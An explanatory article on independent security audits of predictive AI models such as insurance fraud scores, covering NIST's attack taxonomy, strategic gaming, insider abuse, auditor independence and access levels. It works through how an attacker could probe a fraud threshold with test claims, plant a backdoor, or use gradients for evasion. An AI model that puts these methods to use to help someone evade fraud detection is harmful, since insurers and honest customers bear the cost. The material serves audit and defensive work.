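# Independent security audits of predictive AI models

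## What a predictive model is and what it means to audit one

A predictive AI model is a computer program that turns data about a case into a probability, a score or a class. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of illness, banks use them to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and insurers use them to flag claims that may be fraudulent. In an independent security audit, a party that neither built nor operates the model examines it against stated criteria to determine whether someone could attack it or use it to cause harm. The commissioner is the body, such as a hospital, bank or ministry, that orders the audit and then decides on the model's use. The developer is the team or company that built the model and can change it.

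### Predictive models

*Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare* (de Hond, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2022) defines an AI-based prediction model as a data-driven model that gives probabilistic predictions about an individual patient. The model is diagnostic if it predicts the patient's present condition and prognostic if it predicts a future outcome. The input can be anything from age and medical history to genetic markers or an X-ray image. The definition works just as well outside medicine, where the subject might be a borrower, an insurance claim or a pump instead of a patient. The main difficulty for security is that the output depends on the input, so anyone who can influence the input has some control over the output.

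*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides AI systems into predictive and generative ones. Generative systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, produce new material. Predictive systems attract less public attention, but they still made up the majority of industrial applications in March 2025. A generative model can also do a predictive job, such as judging whether a customer's review is friendly or hostile, but most predictive models learn only where the boundary between classes lies.

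A predictive model passes through two stages, training and deployment. In training, the developer feeds an algorithm past cases with known outcomes, and the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a chosen measure of error, called the loss, as far as it can. In deployment, the model predicts unknown outcomes for new cases. Predicting one of several classes is called classification, and predicting a number on a continuous scale is called regression. Attackers can interfere at both stages, and NIST groups attacks on predictive systems into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

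### A fraud score as the running example

Suppose that an insurer scores each incoming claim for possible fraud. The model is invented, and small enough to work through by hand:

z = −3 + 0.5 × (claim in thousands) + 1.2 × (claims last year) − 0.3 × (years as customer)

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The three quantities in brackets are the features, the facts about a case that the model takes in. The training data are old claims that investigators have marked as fraudulent or honest. The training algorithm uses these claims to work out the parameters, the four numbers −3, 0.5, 1.2 and −0.3. The sum z can take any value, so the second formula converts it to a score, p, between 0 and 1, which the insurer can read as a probability of fraud. Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression. The insurer flags a claim for investigation when p is at least 0.5, the decision threshold.

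Take a claim of 6,000 from someone who made one claim last year and has been a customer for two years. Then z = −3 + 3 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, and p is about 0.65. The insurer flags the claim.

A model this small is easy to interpret. Each extra thousand on the claim multiplies the predicted odds of fraud by about 1.65, each extra claim last year multiplies them by about 3.3, and each additional year as a customer cuts them by roughly a quarter. The score is 0.5 when z is 0, which for this customer happens at a claim of 4,800. Smaller claims from this customer go through without investigation.

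The threshold deserves separate attention because the insurer chooses it separately from training. At a threshold of 0.7, the claim of 6,000 would pass even with the same parameters. De Hond and colleagues report that, under medical guidance, a fixed threshold is not always necessary, but where it is, developers should set it carefully with medical experts. An auditor who inspected only the formula would miss a number that somebody can change in seconds, with large effects on who gets investigated. Developers also choose hyperparameters, settings such as the permitted depth of a decision tree, which steer training but are not necessarily part of the finished model.

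A model made up of only four numbers can still count as AI. Most accepted definitions of machine learning do not exclude simple regression, according to *Availability of Evidence for Predictive Machine Learning Algorithms in Primary Care*, a systematic review that left out regression models to keep its own task manageable. Simple models are also vulnerable to attack. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), researchers attacked models that predict defaults on loans between private individuals, altering only the features they treated as changeable. They measured the damage with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good borrower (1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance). Under two of the attacks, it fell from 0.904 to 0.862 for logistic regression, and a neural network ended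 at about 0.87. These losses are moderate, and the logistic regression fared about as well as the more complicated neural network.

The models do differ in how much an auditor can learn by inspecting them. De Hond and colleagues note that the literature treats linear regression and decision trees as interpretable in themselves, and neural networks as black boxes that need extra tools to show how much each feature matters. Such insight can help an auditor find where a model would be easiest to attack. A fraudster who obtained the insurer's formula could learn the same from it.

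### From spam filters to medicine and finance

Research on how people adapt their behaviour to get past a classifier began with email spam. Spam detectors were among the first security tools to use machine learning and therefore, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), among the first to be attacked. Vassilev and colleagues trace the earliest work to Kearns and Li in 1988, but the field is usually dated from 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get spam past simple filters and leave it readable. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, also date the field from 2004 and reject the common belief that it began in 2014, when images with imperceptible alterations were found to fool deep neural networks. By then researchers had been classifying,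 carrying out and countering such attacks for a decade. In medicine, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, fooled image classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, and identified billing fraud as a possible motive. There were some early studies in finance too, but *Foe for Fraud* (2025) still described the effect of such attacks on models trained on tables of card transactions as "largely unexplored", and confirmed that small changes to the data worked there as well. By that year there were enough attacks on tabular data for a systematic literature review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025).

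### Criteria, evidence and an outside judge

The vocabulary of auditing is much older than these attacks and comes mostly from quality management. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining objective evidence and establishing how far it meets the audit criteria. An audit therefore needs criteria, evidence, and someone from outside to judge the evidence against the criteria.

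The criteria are requirements set before anyone looks at the evidence. They can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. For the fraud score, one criterion might be that only two named managers may change the decision threshold and that every change must be logged. An auditor who finds a practice strange cannot say that it fails unless it breaches a criterion.

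Evidence has to be verifiable. ISO allows for observation, measurement and tests as well as documents, so an auditor of the fraud score could read the log, ask the two managers how they use it, and then try to change the threshold from an ordinary employee's account. If the attempt succeeds, the auditor compares that evidence with the criterion and reaches a finding, in this case a nonconformity. ISO also uses "finding" for a result that meets the requirement, but security auditors mostly keep the word for weaknesses.

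ISO distinguishes three types of audit by who carries them out. An organisation can audit itself (first party), or be audited by a customer or other interested party (second party) or by an independent body (third party), for instance for certification or to enforce a regulation. A hospital that examines the supplier of its risk model is a second party. Although it did not build the model, it runs it and depends on it, and its reputation may be tied to the decision to buy it, so its examination is not an independent audit in the sense used here. The hospital can still commission an independent audit, but it would need to agree with the developer on how much the auditor sees, from outputs alone to the full parameters.

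Auditors of predictive models can borrow only so much from this standard. ISO wrote it for management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives, and it concentrates on first- and second-party audits. It allows other uses, provided the people involved consider what special competence they need. That condition is demanding for a predictive model, because somebody on the team has to know how to attack a classifier.

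### Validation, monitoring, penetration tests and red teams

Several other kinds of examination resemble a security audit, and a developer may well offer one of them when a commissioner asks for an audit.

Performance validation measures how well a model predicts. De Hond and colleagues separate internal validation, on unseen data from the same population and setting as the training data, from external validation, on data from a different population or setting. Both measure discrimination, whether the model ranks fraudulent claims above honest ones, and calibration, whether about 65 in every 100 claims with a score of 0.65 are fraudulent. In the literature, external validation by independent researchers is preferred, so independence alone doesn't distinguish an audit from validation. An audit differs because it tests claims an attacker would choose to make the model fail, rather than claims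 as they happened to arrive. Biggio and Roli compare two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate on ordinary data but falls behind the other as simulated attacks grow stronger, so a commissioner who had only the validation report would buy the one that is weaker under strong attack.

Monitoring continues for as long as a model is in use. De Hond and colleagues describe it as the work of the developer and the organisation that uses the model, who watch for changes in areas such as error rates, input data quality, user complaints and the population. Auditing is a periodic check by an independent third party, and it covers the monitoring itself. The insurer's staff might notice in a monthly chart that the share of flagged claims has dropped from 8 to 5 per cent. An auditor would ask whether anyone is required to look at that chart, what they must do when the share changes, and whether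 a patient fraudster could keep their fraud too small to change it.

In a penetration test, a tester tries to break into a system, with permission, to find out whether a real intruder could. De Hond and colleagues list it among the stress tests that software for prediction models should undergo, along with load tests and tests of single components. A penetration test provides valuable evidence, but one that concentrates on servers and passwords can overlook the model. Finlayson and colleagues stress that attackers can sway a model's output without access to the model or the machines it runs on, just by submitting data to it, as the fraudster does by trimming a claim to 4,700.

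Red teaming is a looser term, which Vassilev and colleagues define in their glossary as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. A red team need not work from a list of requirements, so it can find weaknesses that no one thought to forbid. Its members can all be employees of the developer. An independent auditor may hire a red team or a penetration tester, or do the same work personally. The results become part of an audit once someone from outside the developer assesses them against criteria.

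### Whether ordinary software security is enough

The contrast between monitoring and auditing comes from a broader review by De Hond and colleagues, who set out to collect practical guidance for people who build, test and introduce prediction models in healthcare. They searched three databases for literature from January 2000 to January 2021, followed up reference lists, and asked 14 experts from universities and industry for further sources. The search found 2,683 documents after duplicates were removed. They kept 72, of which 27 came from the databases, 23 from reference lists and other manual searching, and 22 from the experts. They organized the guidance into six phases, from collecting data to daily use, and treated security as one of six topics that cut across the phases.

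The reviewers found plenty of guidance on preparing data and on developing and validating models, but less on software, impact and everyday use. Their selection may explain part of this imbalance, because they excluded guidance for governing institutions and documents confined to legal or governance frameworks, where one would expect to find rules on auditing. It less easily explains their finding on security. They identified ten standards and guidance documents on cybersecurity, several of them specific to medical devices, but still found it unclear whether such standards suffice against attacks aimed at prediction models in particular. *Guideline for high-quality diagnostic and prognostic applications of AI in healthcare*, a Dutch guideline by van Smeden, Moons and colleagues that shares several authors with the review, sets out requirements for developers and testers, software manufacturers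 and care organisations, but is not legally binding.

In January 2026, NIST circulated an outline (NIST, 2026) that matches the attacks in its taxonomy with controls from its general catalogue of security measures. It covers two everyday uses of predictive models, forecasting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants. Penetration testing appears twice among the proposed controls, once on its own and once as something developers do. Dozens of other controls cover access, logging and the checking of inputs. NIST planned to release a full draft for public comment by the third quarter of its fiscal year, which ended in June. On 20 October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (renamed after an executive order changed the government's word for AI), still listed nothing newer on predictive models than the January outline.

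## Security weaknesses and malicious abuse

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a property that a system is meant to have. Security specialists usually name three such properties. A system has integrity if its results are the ones its data and rules should produce, availability if people can use it when they need it, and confidentiality if it keeps restricted information from outsiders. A fraudster who gets a false claim past the insurer's fraud score breaks its integrity. Someone who overloads the scoring service until claims pile up breaks its availability, and a competitor who works out the four parameters breaks its confidentiality.

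Malicious abuse is harmful use of a model that may be working as designed. For example, a claims handler who looks up a neighbour's fraud score and tells others on the street harms the neighbour, even though the score is correct and the handler's password is genuine. Whoever commissions an audit will normally want protection from abuse as well as from attack, although the best-known classification of attacks on predictive models leaves abuse out.

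### NIST's taxonomy for predictive AI

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by whether the attack happens during training or deployment.

The attacker's goals correspond to the three properties, though researchers in this field tend to say "privacy" where other security specialists would say "confidentiality". An availability breakdown keeps other users from getting timely and reliable results. The attacker can poison the training data until the model is useless to everyone, or submit inputs that take an unusual amount of computation (an energy-latency attack). An integrity violation makes the model give the predictions the attacker wants, through evasion, poisoning or a backdoor. A privacy compromise reveals something about the model or its training data, such as whether the data included a particular person's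 claim.

The same technique can serve different goals. An attacker might add false labels to the insurer's old claims to get one gang's claims approved or to ruin the model's accuracy overall, so an auditor who finds such labels still has to work out what effect they would have.

NIST lists six capabilities. One of them, the label limit, is really a restriction on what the attacker can do.

| Capability | What it means for the fraud score | Attacks it allows |
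|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Adding or altering old claims | Data poisoning, backdoors |
| Label limit | Adding old claims without deciding whether they count as fraudulent | Clean-label poisoning |
| Model control | Changing the four parameters | Model poisoning |
| Source code control | Altering the training program or a library it uses | Backdoors |
| Testing data control | Changing a new claim before the model scores it | Evasion, setting off a backdoor |
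| Query access | Submitting claims and reading the answers | Black-box evasion, energy-latency attacks, many privacy attacks |

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, while a black-box attacker has little or nothing beyond the ordinary interface. Few real attackers know as much as a white-box attacker. Vassilev and colleagues include the white-box case mainly to test a system against the worst case, and they call black-box attacks the most practical. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, like a former employee who remembers that last year's claims count against a customer, but not by how much.

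An auditor can use these categories together to define a threat specifically enough to test. For example, one threat to the fraud score is a policyholder who wants a false claim paid, controls what goes on the claim form, knows the score's three features but not its parameters, and learns only whether the insurer investigates.

The taxonomy excludes attacks on the computers around a model, which it leaves to traditional cybersecurity, and flaws that arise without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. It also does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how the model is used.

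### Where misuse appears, and where it does not

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker bypasses technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system, such as training that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. Their taxonomy for predictive AI has no such category. NIST's summary of the publication also lists misuse only among attacks on generative systems.

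A plausible reason for the difference is that a chatbot can do so many things that its owner has to block some of them, and an attacker can try to get around those blocks. A fraud model returns a score and usually has no refusals to bypass. But people can do harm without bypassing anything, and even for generative AI, NIST's definition of a misuse attack excludes harm done with a chatbot that doesn't block the harmful use.

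An auditor who used the predictive taxonomy as the whole audit plan would check whether policyholders can fool the fraud score, whether someone has tampered with the old claims, and whether the model leaks information. The plan would not prompt the auditor to ask about employees who read scores out of curiosity, or managers who put the scores to a new use. An ordinary security audit might not catch these people either, because they have valid accounts and don't break into anything. The taxonomy sets out to classify attacks on the statistical workings of models, so I would not call this omission a defect, but it would be a mistake to treat the taxonomy as a list of everything that can go wrong.

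### Applicants who adapt to the rule

People who know how a model decides will often change what they do, and some of those changes are welcome. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) begin with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy "an attic full of unread books". Hardt and colleagues call this gaming and define it as gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules".

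Hardt and colleagues model the gaming of a classifier as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant, having seen it, may change his features at a known cost. Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected will change his features if he can get accepted at a cost below 2. Jury scores a point only for classifying Contestant correctly on his original features, so the changes don't affect which decision is correct. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for learning a classifier close to the best possible for a broad class of cost functions, but they prove that the problem is computationally intractable (NP-hard) for cost functions in general. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. They reject secrecy as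 a robust defence because information about a classifier can leak, and outsiders can often infer it from the decisions.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50, a loan is worth 600 to an applicant, and each extra point costs an applicant 100. Everyone with a true score of at least 44 will then buy any points they need to reach 50. If the bought points don't reflect real creditworthiness, the bank can raise the cutoff to 56. An applicant with a true score of 50 will still pay 600 for the six extra points, but one with 49 would have to pay 700 and gives up. The bank then lends to the same people it would have chosen if nobody had gamed the score.

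*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear classifiers and linear costs: the threshold should rise by the largest increase in score that an applicant can profitably buy. But the applicant with a true score of 50 now spends 600 to look better to the model. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) reviews earlier work on this social cost and on the unfairness when some people can game a model more easily than others. An auditor who recommends a stricter threshold should mention both problems.

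Now suppose the improvement is real. An applicant pays off a credit card, which raises the score from 45 to 50 and makes repayment more likely. A threshold of 56 would discourage this applicant from improving at all. Shrivastava and colleagues show that, with a single score, the best threshold for real improvement lies between the two other thresholds, here 50 and 56. Their proof assumes that someone who rises to 50 is as likely to repay as someone who was already there. Applicants who fake their improvement violate this assumption, so a bank would need evidence that it holds before relying on the result.

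*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement by what an adaptation causes. It is gaming if it changes the prediction but not the true outcome, and improvement if it changes the outcome for the better. In the paper's example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, an applicant who contributes more has improved. If good programmers simply tend to contribute, the applicant has only gamed the model. Past data on applicants could look the same in both cases.

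Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause the outcome. An auditor also can't tell whether a model encourages improvement just by checking which features it uses, because a model that uses only symptoms of ability can still do so if changing a symptom together with its cause is easier than changing the symptom alone. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites a related condition from earlier research, that people will improve only if some way of improving is more efficient than every way of gaming.

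An auditor can reach a useful finding without solving the whole causal problem. An applicant who pays off a credit card has exposed no vulnerability and abused nothing. A second applicant, who borrows 5,000 from a friend for the one day on which the bank reads account balances, has exposed a vulnerability, because an easy, temporary change to an input has made the prediction wrong. A third applicant, who forges the bank statement, exploits the same weakness and also commits fraud. The auditor can cover both the borrowed money and the forgery by reporting that the model relies on a balance that is easy to change and that nobody checks. The bank could use a verified six-month average instead.

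Recording it this way also keeps the auditor out of an argument about blame. Miller and colleagues observe that "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually from the system operator's point of view. The same person may also both game the system and improve. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) studies applicants who do both, where the classifier sees only the features they report.

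### A clinic that picks its billing codes

The person who games the model in the loan example presents a false picture. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from American medical billing in which every statement is true. Clinics send insurers codes for diagnoses and services, and insurers check the codes with automated fraud detectors that increasingly use machine learning. Some clinics commit fraud by upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. The Endocrine Society's website, by contrast, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because the insurer would probably refuse the claim. It recommended the codes for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

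A doctor who follows this advice leaves out one true code and sends other true ones, and the patient gets coverage that the insurer would otherwise have denied. Finlayson and colleagues place this in a grey zone between fraud and well-intentioned practice. They raise a similar question about a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and types in phrases chosen to get the prescription past an insurer's risk model.

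I think the vulnerability is easier to establish than the abuse. If an insurer's model makes a different decision when the same patient and treatment are described in a medically equivalent way, the model is inconsistent, whether or not the treatment should be covered. An auditor could have doctors recode 200 old claims in equivalent ways and count how many decisions change. The insurer and its regulators would have to decide whether to pay all of those claims or refuse them all.

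In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attacks in healthcare, though cruder manipulation was extremely common. They warned that software could one day search for the most profitable combinations of billing codes. One safeguard they proposed was taking a digital fingerprint of each image or record at the moment of capture, so that investigators could detect later changes. This would expose a clinic that altered a photograph of a mole before sending it, but not a dermatologist who angled the camera to get the desired result, or a carefully chosen set of accurate billing codes.

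### Insiders and authorities

Some people can abuse a system without tricking it because they already have permission to use it. Røstad's *An extended misuse case notation* describes an example from hospital records. Staff can normally open only the records of patients on their own ward, but in an emergency there may be no time to register the patient there, so hospitals let staff override the rule. The override has to be available at all times, so staff can also use it to snoop. Røstad treats it as a vulnerability open to insiders, meaning misusers who belong to an authorised group. Removing the override would endanger patients. Her countermeasures are to audit its use and to make staff aware of the consequences of misusing it.

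A risk score in the same record creates the same temptation. A nurse could look up a colleague's predicted risk of serious illness even though the score is accurate and the system is working properly. An insurance clerk could change a friend's fraud score from 0.65 to 0.40 before it reaches the investigators, which would compromise the integrity of the decision without altering the model. Under NIST's taxonomy, the clerk's tampering would be an ordinary cybersecurity problem. An auditor who tested only the model would miss both abuses.

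Abuse is harder to audit for when the abuser is an institution. Suppose a welfare ministry buys a model to predict which families may need a social worker, and later gives the scores to the police, who use them to decide whom to watch. Nobody has manipulated the model, and every transfer was authorized. Better accuracy would only make the surveillance more effective. The ministry may also have commissioned the audit, in which case the possible abuser helps to set its scope. An auditor can still establish some facts, such as whether the system allows bulk export of scores, whether it records a purpose for each transfer, and whether anyone deletes the scores once the original purpose has ended.

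### A drug-discovery model turned to harm

People can also use a model for the opposite of its intended purpose. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes an exercise by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for medicines, after it was invited to speak about misuse at an arms control conference. The company's software was meant to steer the search away from toxic compounds. The researchers directed it towards them instead, and within hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. The exercise showed how easily the search could be reversed, but nobody made any of the molecules, so it did not establish how many of the predictions were right.

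The usual repairs for a vulnerability would not prevent this kind of abuse, because a toxicity predictor that resists tampering and makes fewer mistakes is more useful both to a chemist who wants a safe drug and to one who wants a poison. The researchers' proposed safeguards mostly concern people and access: a controlled public interface with code and data available on request, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and ethical training for students. An auditor could check whether the developer screens requests for code and data and can cut off a user, but would find little to check once anyone can download the model.

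The researchers also admitted that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them in decades of work. Auditors may miss forms of abuse for the same reason, because they can only test for those that somebody has thought of.

### Writing an abuse case

Software engineers have a method for thinking about malicious abuse systematically. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) adapted the use case, a short description of how someone uses a system to get something done. An abuse case describes a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, an actor or another stakeholder. The interaction must be complete, so if an intruder learns a secret encryption key, that only becomes an abuse case when somebody uses the key to reveal a message or posts it on a public website.

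McDermott and Fox start with the list of legitimate users, ask which of them might turn malicious, and then add outsiders. They describe each actor's resources, skills and long-term objectives. They treat the malicious version of a user as a separate actor, partly because customers can be sensitive about the suggestion that their own staff are a threat. Each abuse case describes the least privilege the actor would need to abuse, the wider range of privileges an attacker might use, and the harm in the user's own terms, such as "Customers wait six weeks for their money" rather than "unauthorised state change". Finally, they check that the cases are about equally detailed, that none is missing, and that there are not too many, though they urge caution about dismissing a case as unlikely.

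An auditor can summarize this in a few lines that state who the actor is, what they want, what access they have, what harm follows, and what safeguards already exist. An example for the fraud score might read as follows.

| Element | Abuse case: delaying honest claims |
|---|---|
| Actor | One of the two managers who may change the decision threshold |
| Motive | A bonus that depends on low payouts before the end of the quarter |
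| Access | The right to change the threshold, which the manager already has |
| Action | Lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 in the last month of the quarter, then restores it |
| Harm | Honest customers wait weeks for money while investigators check their claims |
| Existing barrier | A log of threshold changes, which only the two managers read |

The change lowers the smallest claim that triggers an investigation from 4,800 to about 3,100 for the customer in the running example, and the scores remain as accurate as before.

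The manager has also obeyed the insurer's rule on threshold changes, so a test from an ordinary employee's account would find nothing wrong. To look for abuse, the auditor can instead compare the dates in the log with the ends of quarters, or change the threshold in a test copy and see whether anybody outside the department finds out. A sensible remedy would be to have threshold changes approved by someone whose pay does not depend on payouts.

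Abuse cases are easy to write and easy for a commissioner to understand, but their quality depends on who contributes to them. Røstad, who added insiders and vulnerabilities to a later version of the method, concedes that a complete overview of all risks is infeasible. It seems wise to ask both claims handlers and customers, because claims handlers know shortcuts that a security specialist would not guess, and customers know how a six-week delay harms them.

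### Whether abuse belongs in a technical audit

One could argue that auditors should not judge the purposes a model is used for. Whether the police may use a welfare score is a matter for legislators and courts, and skill at attacking classifiers gives an auditor no special authority on it. Tests do not reveal intentions, and two managers may lower the same threshold for opposite reasons. An auditor who judges purposes may impose private opinions on a commissioner who asked about security. Early intervention could also lock medicine into inaccurate threat models and unwieldy regulation, as Finlayson and colleagues accept, although they favour some early safeguards.

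If a security audit ignores abuse, a system can pass even though its most harmful use requires no attack. The law or the audit's commissioner has to decide which uses are legitimate, but the auditor can test whether the system enforces that decision, using the same kinds of evidence as for any other security question. For example, if a ministry's rules say that only social workers may see the scores, the auditor can log in with a test police account and try to open one. If there is no rule, the auditor can't report a breach, but can still describe the potential abuse and report that nothing prevents it. The commissioner then has to decide openly whether to allow that use.

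The reply is strongest for abuse by insiders, because the commissioner normally wants to stop them and has the means to. It is much weaker when the commissioner itself may abuse the model. A ministry can pass the audit in March with the model's export function switched off, then switch it back on in April. To catch that, somebody other than the ministry would need the right to order another audit and see the result.

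## Who audits, and what they are allowed to see

The ministry can switch its export function back on in April because it decides when the auditor comes and who reads the report. Even an auditor who had no part in building or running the model may depend on the ministry for the next contract. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found audits of algorithms were generally limited in scope, independence, access, professionalism and public disclosure. Scope, independence and access are hard to separate in practice, because whoever controls access to a model can usually bargain over the rest.

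### The parts of independence

Suppose the insurer bought its fraud score from a software company. If that company chooses the auditor, it can avoid firms known for finding problems. If it also pays the auditor, even an honest one has an incentive to write a favorable report, which is more likely to bring repeat business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a statement from a developer of language models, sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it.

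Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the large AI companies pay for assessments through a common fund, because charitable support is unpredictable and too small. Hospitals or insurers that buy similar models could do the same. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But it still depends on OpenAI, which covers the computing costs, supplies the devices and approves the staff.

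Control over an audit's scope is harder to notice than control over its funding. If the software company asks for a test of the formula alone, the audit leaves out the threshold, and the company can still truthfully advertise that its model passed. Control over publication matters after the testing is done. A developer can veto the report outright or, less crudely, delay it or remove the evidence and leave the conclusions.

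An auditor that also sells repairs has a reason to find faults, and at the retest it must judge its own work. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Casper and colleagues offer as a precedent for rules on auditor independence, bars accountants from designing the financial systems of listed companies they audit. In AI, the separation between auditing and other services is less clear. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, yet OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, which they will use to make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. Such work can be valuable, and a small hospital may save money by letting the firm that found a weakness repair it, but the hospital should then hire a different firm for the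 retest.

### Five kinds of auditor

The table gives typical arrangements. Contracts and national laws vary.

| Auditor | Who chooses and pays | Who sets the scope | Who can hold back the report | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | Up to white-box |
| Consultancy hired by the commissioner | The commissioner | The commissioner, as far as the developer cooperates | The commissioner, and the developer where it can claim trade secrets | Whatever the purchase contract secured |
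| State audit office | The state, by law | The office | Usually nobody, apart from secrecy laws | Government records, but not always a supplier's parameters |
| Accredited laboratory | Usually the developer | A published test standard | Usually the developer | Whatever the standard requires |
| Uninvited researcher | The researcher, a university or a newspaper | The researcher | Nobody directly, though the developer can threaten to sue | Black-box |

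Auditors with more access tend to have less independence. The developer's own consultancy can see everything but needs permission to publish any of it. Uninvited researchers can publish whatever they find, but they have only a customer's access. A commissioner can avoid some of this trade-off by writing access for a future auditor into the purchase contract, because the developer will have little reason to agree to it after the sale.

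A state audit office is the best auditor for the ministry in the opening example, because the ministry can neither cancel the audit nor choose a friendlier auditor. However, its mandate normally covers only public money, so it would have no authority to audit a private insurer's fraud score. An accredited laboratory, whose competence another body has checked, puts every product through the same tests, so its results can be compared. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But a laboratory that keeps to a fixed list of tests will miss attacks invented after the list was written.

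### What each level of access lets an auditor establish

A black-box auditor of the fraud score submits test claims and learns only whether the insurer investigates them, as a policyholder would. For the customer in the running example, the auditor starts with a range of 0 to 10,000, tries a claim of 5,000, then one of 2,500, and keeps halving the range. About ten claims are enough to place the limit of 4,800 to within 10. The result shows that a fraudster could do the same. It holds for the system as it runs today, with its current threshold, even if the system differs from its documentation, but it does not give the limit for any other customer.

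With grey-box access, the auditor might also see the score. Each answer then shows how close a claim came to the threshold, and comparing two claims that differ in one feature shows how much that feature affects the score. A white-box auditor can read this from the four parameters without submitting test claims. The claim of 6,000 has z = 0.6, so a fraudster has to lower z by just over 0.6. That takes a cut of a little more than 1,200 in the claim or slightly more than two further years as a customer. The auditor can repeat the calculation for all the insurer's customers. Nobody can read a large neural network this way, but white-box access supplies its gradient, a list of how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. An attack program can use the gradient to move the output towards the result the attacker wants.

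Casper and colleagues add a category that they call outside-the-box access. It covers material around a model that white-box access does not include, such as source code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor who has only the model's four parameters cannot check the old claims for false labels or find out who changed the threshold last quarter.

### The case against black-box audits

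Casper and colleagues argue that a black-box auditor can't try every possible input and so has to guess which ones matter, which is unreliable for failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as backdoors. Suppose a dishonest programmer has made the fraud software pass any claim for exactly 7,312.48. There are a million possible amounts below 10,000, counted to the cent, so a thousand random test claims would have about one chance in a thousand of including that one, whereas somebody reading the source code could find the line in an afternoon.

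A failed test proves that a model has a weakness, but passing any finite number of tests does not prove that it has none unless the auditor makes assumptions about the untested inputs. The result also depends on the choice of tests. A developer who learns what the tests are can correct the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

A black-box auditor also has difficulty finding out why an attack succeeded or failed. If the insurer's software has a filter that rejects odd-looking claims before the model scores them, the auditor cannot tell whether the filter or the model stopped an attack, and so cannot predict what will happen when somebody replaces the filter. The auditor also cannot rely on explanations worked out from inputs and outputs alone, because they often misidentify the features that caused a decision. The developer then receives a list of failures with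 little indication of how to repair them, and may train the model on the failed examples without removing the cause.

White-box attacks on image classifiers find weaknesses much more effectively than an unguided search. Many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones, in which the attacker either develops an attack on a different model and tries it on the target or estimates the gradient from many queries. An auditor who has to work this way spends the audit budget recovering information the developer could have provided. For this reason, Casper and colleagues recommend white-box audits even for systems that outsiders will only use as black boxes. Once the auditor finds a fault, outside-the-box access lets them trace it to the data or decision that produced it.

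"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that audit reports should disclose the auditor's access and methods, because nobody can interpret the results without that information. It also concludes that auditors need more than black-box access where society wants closer scrutiny.

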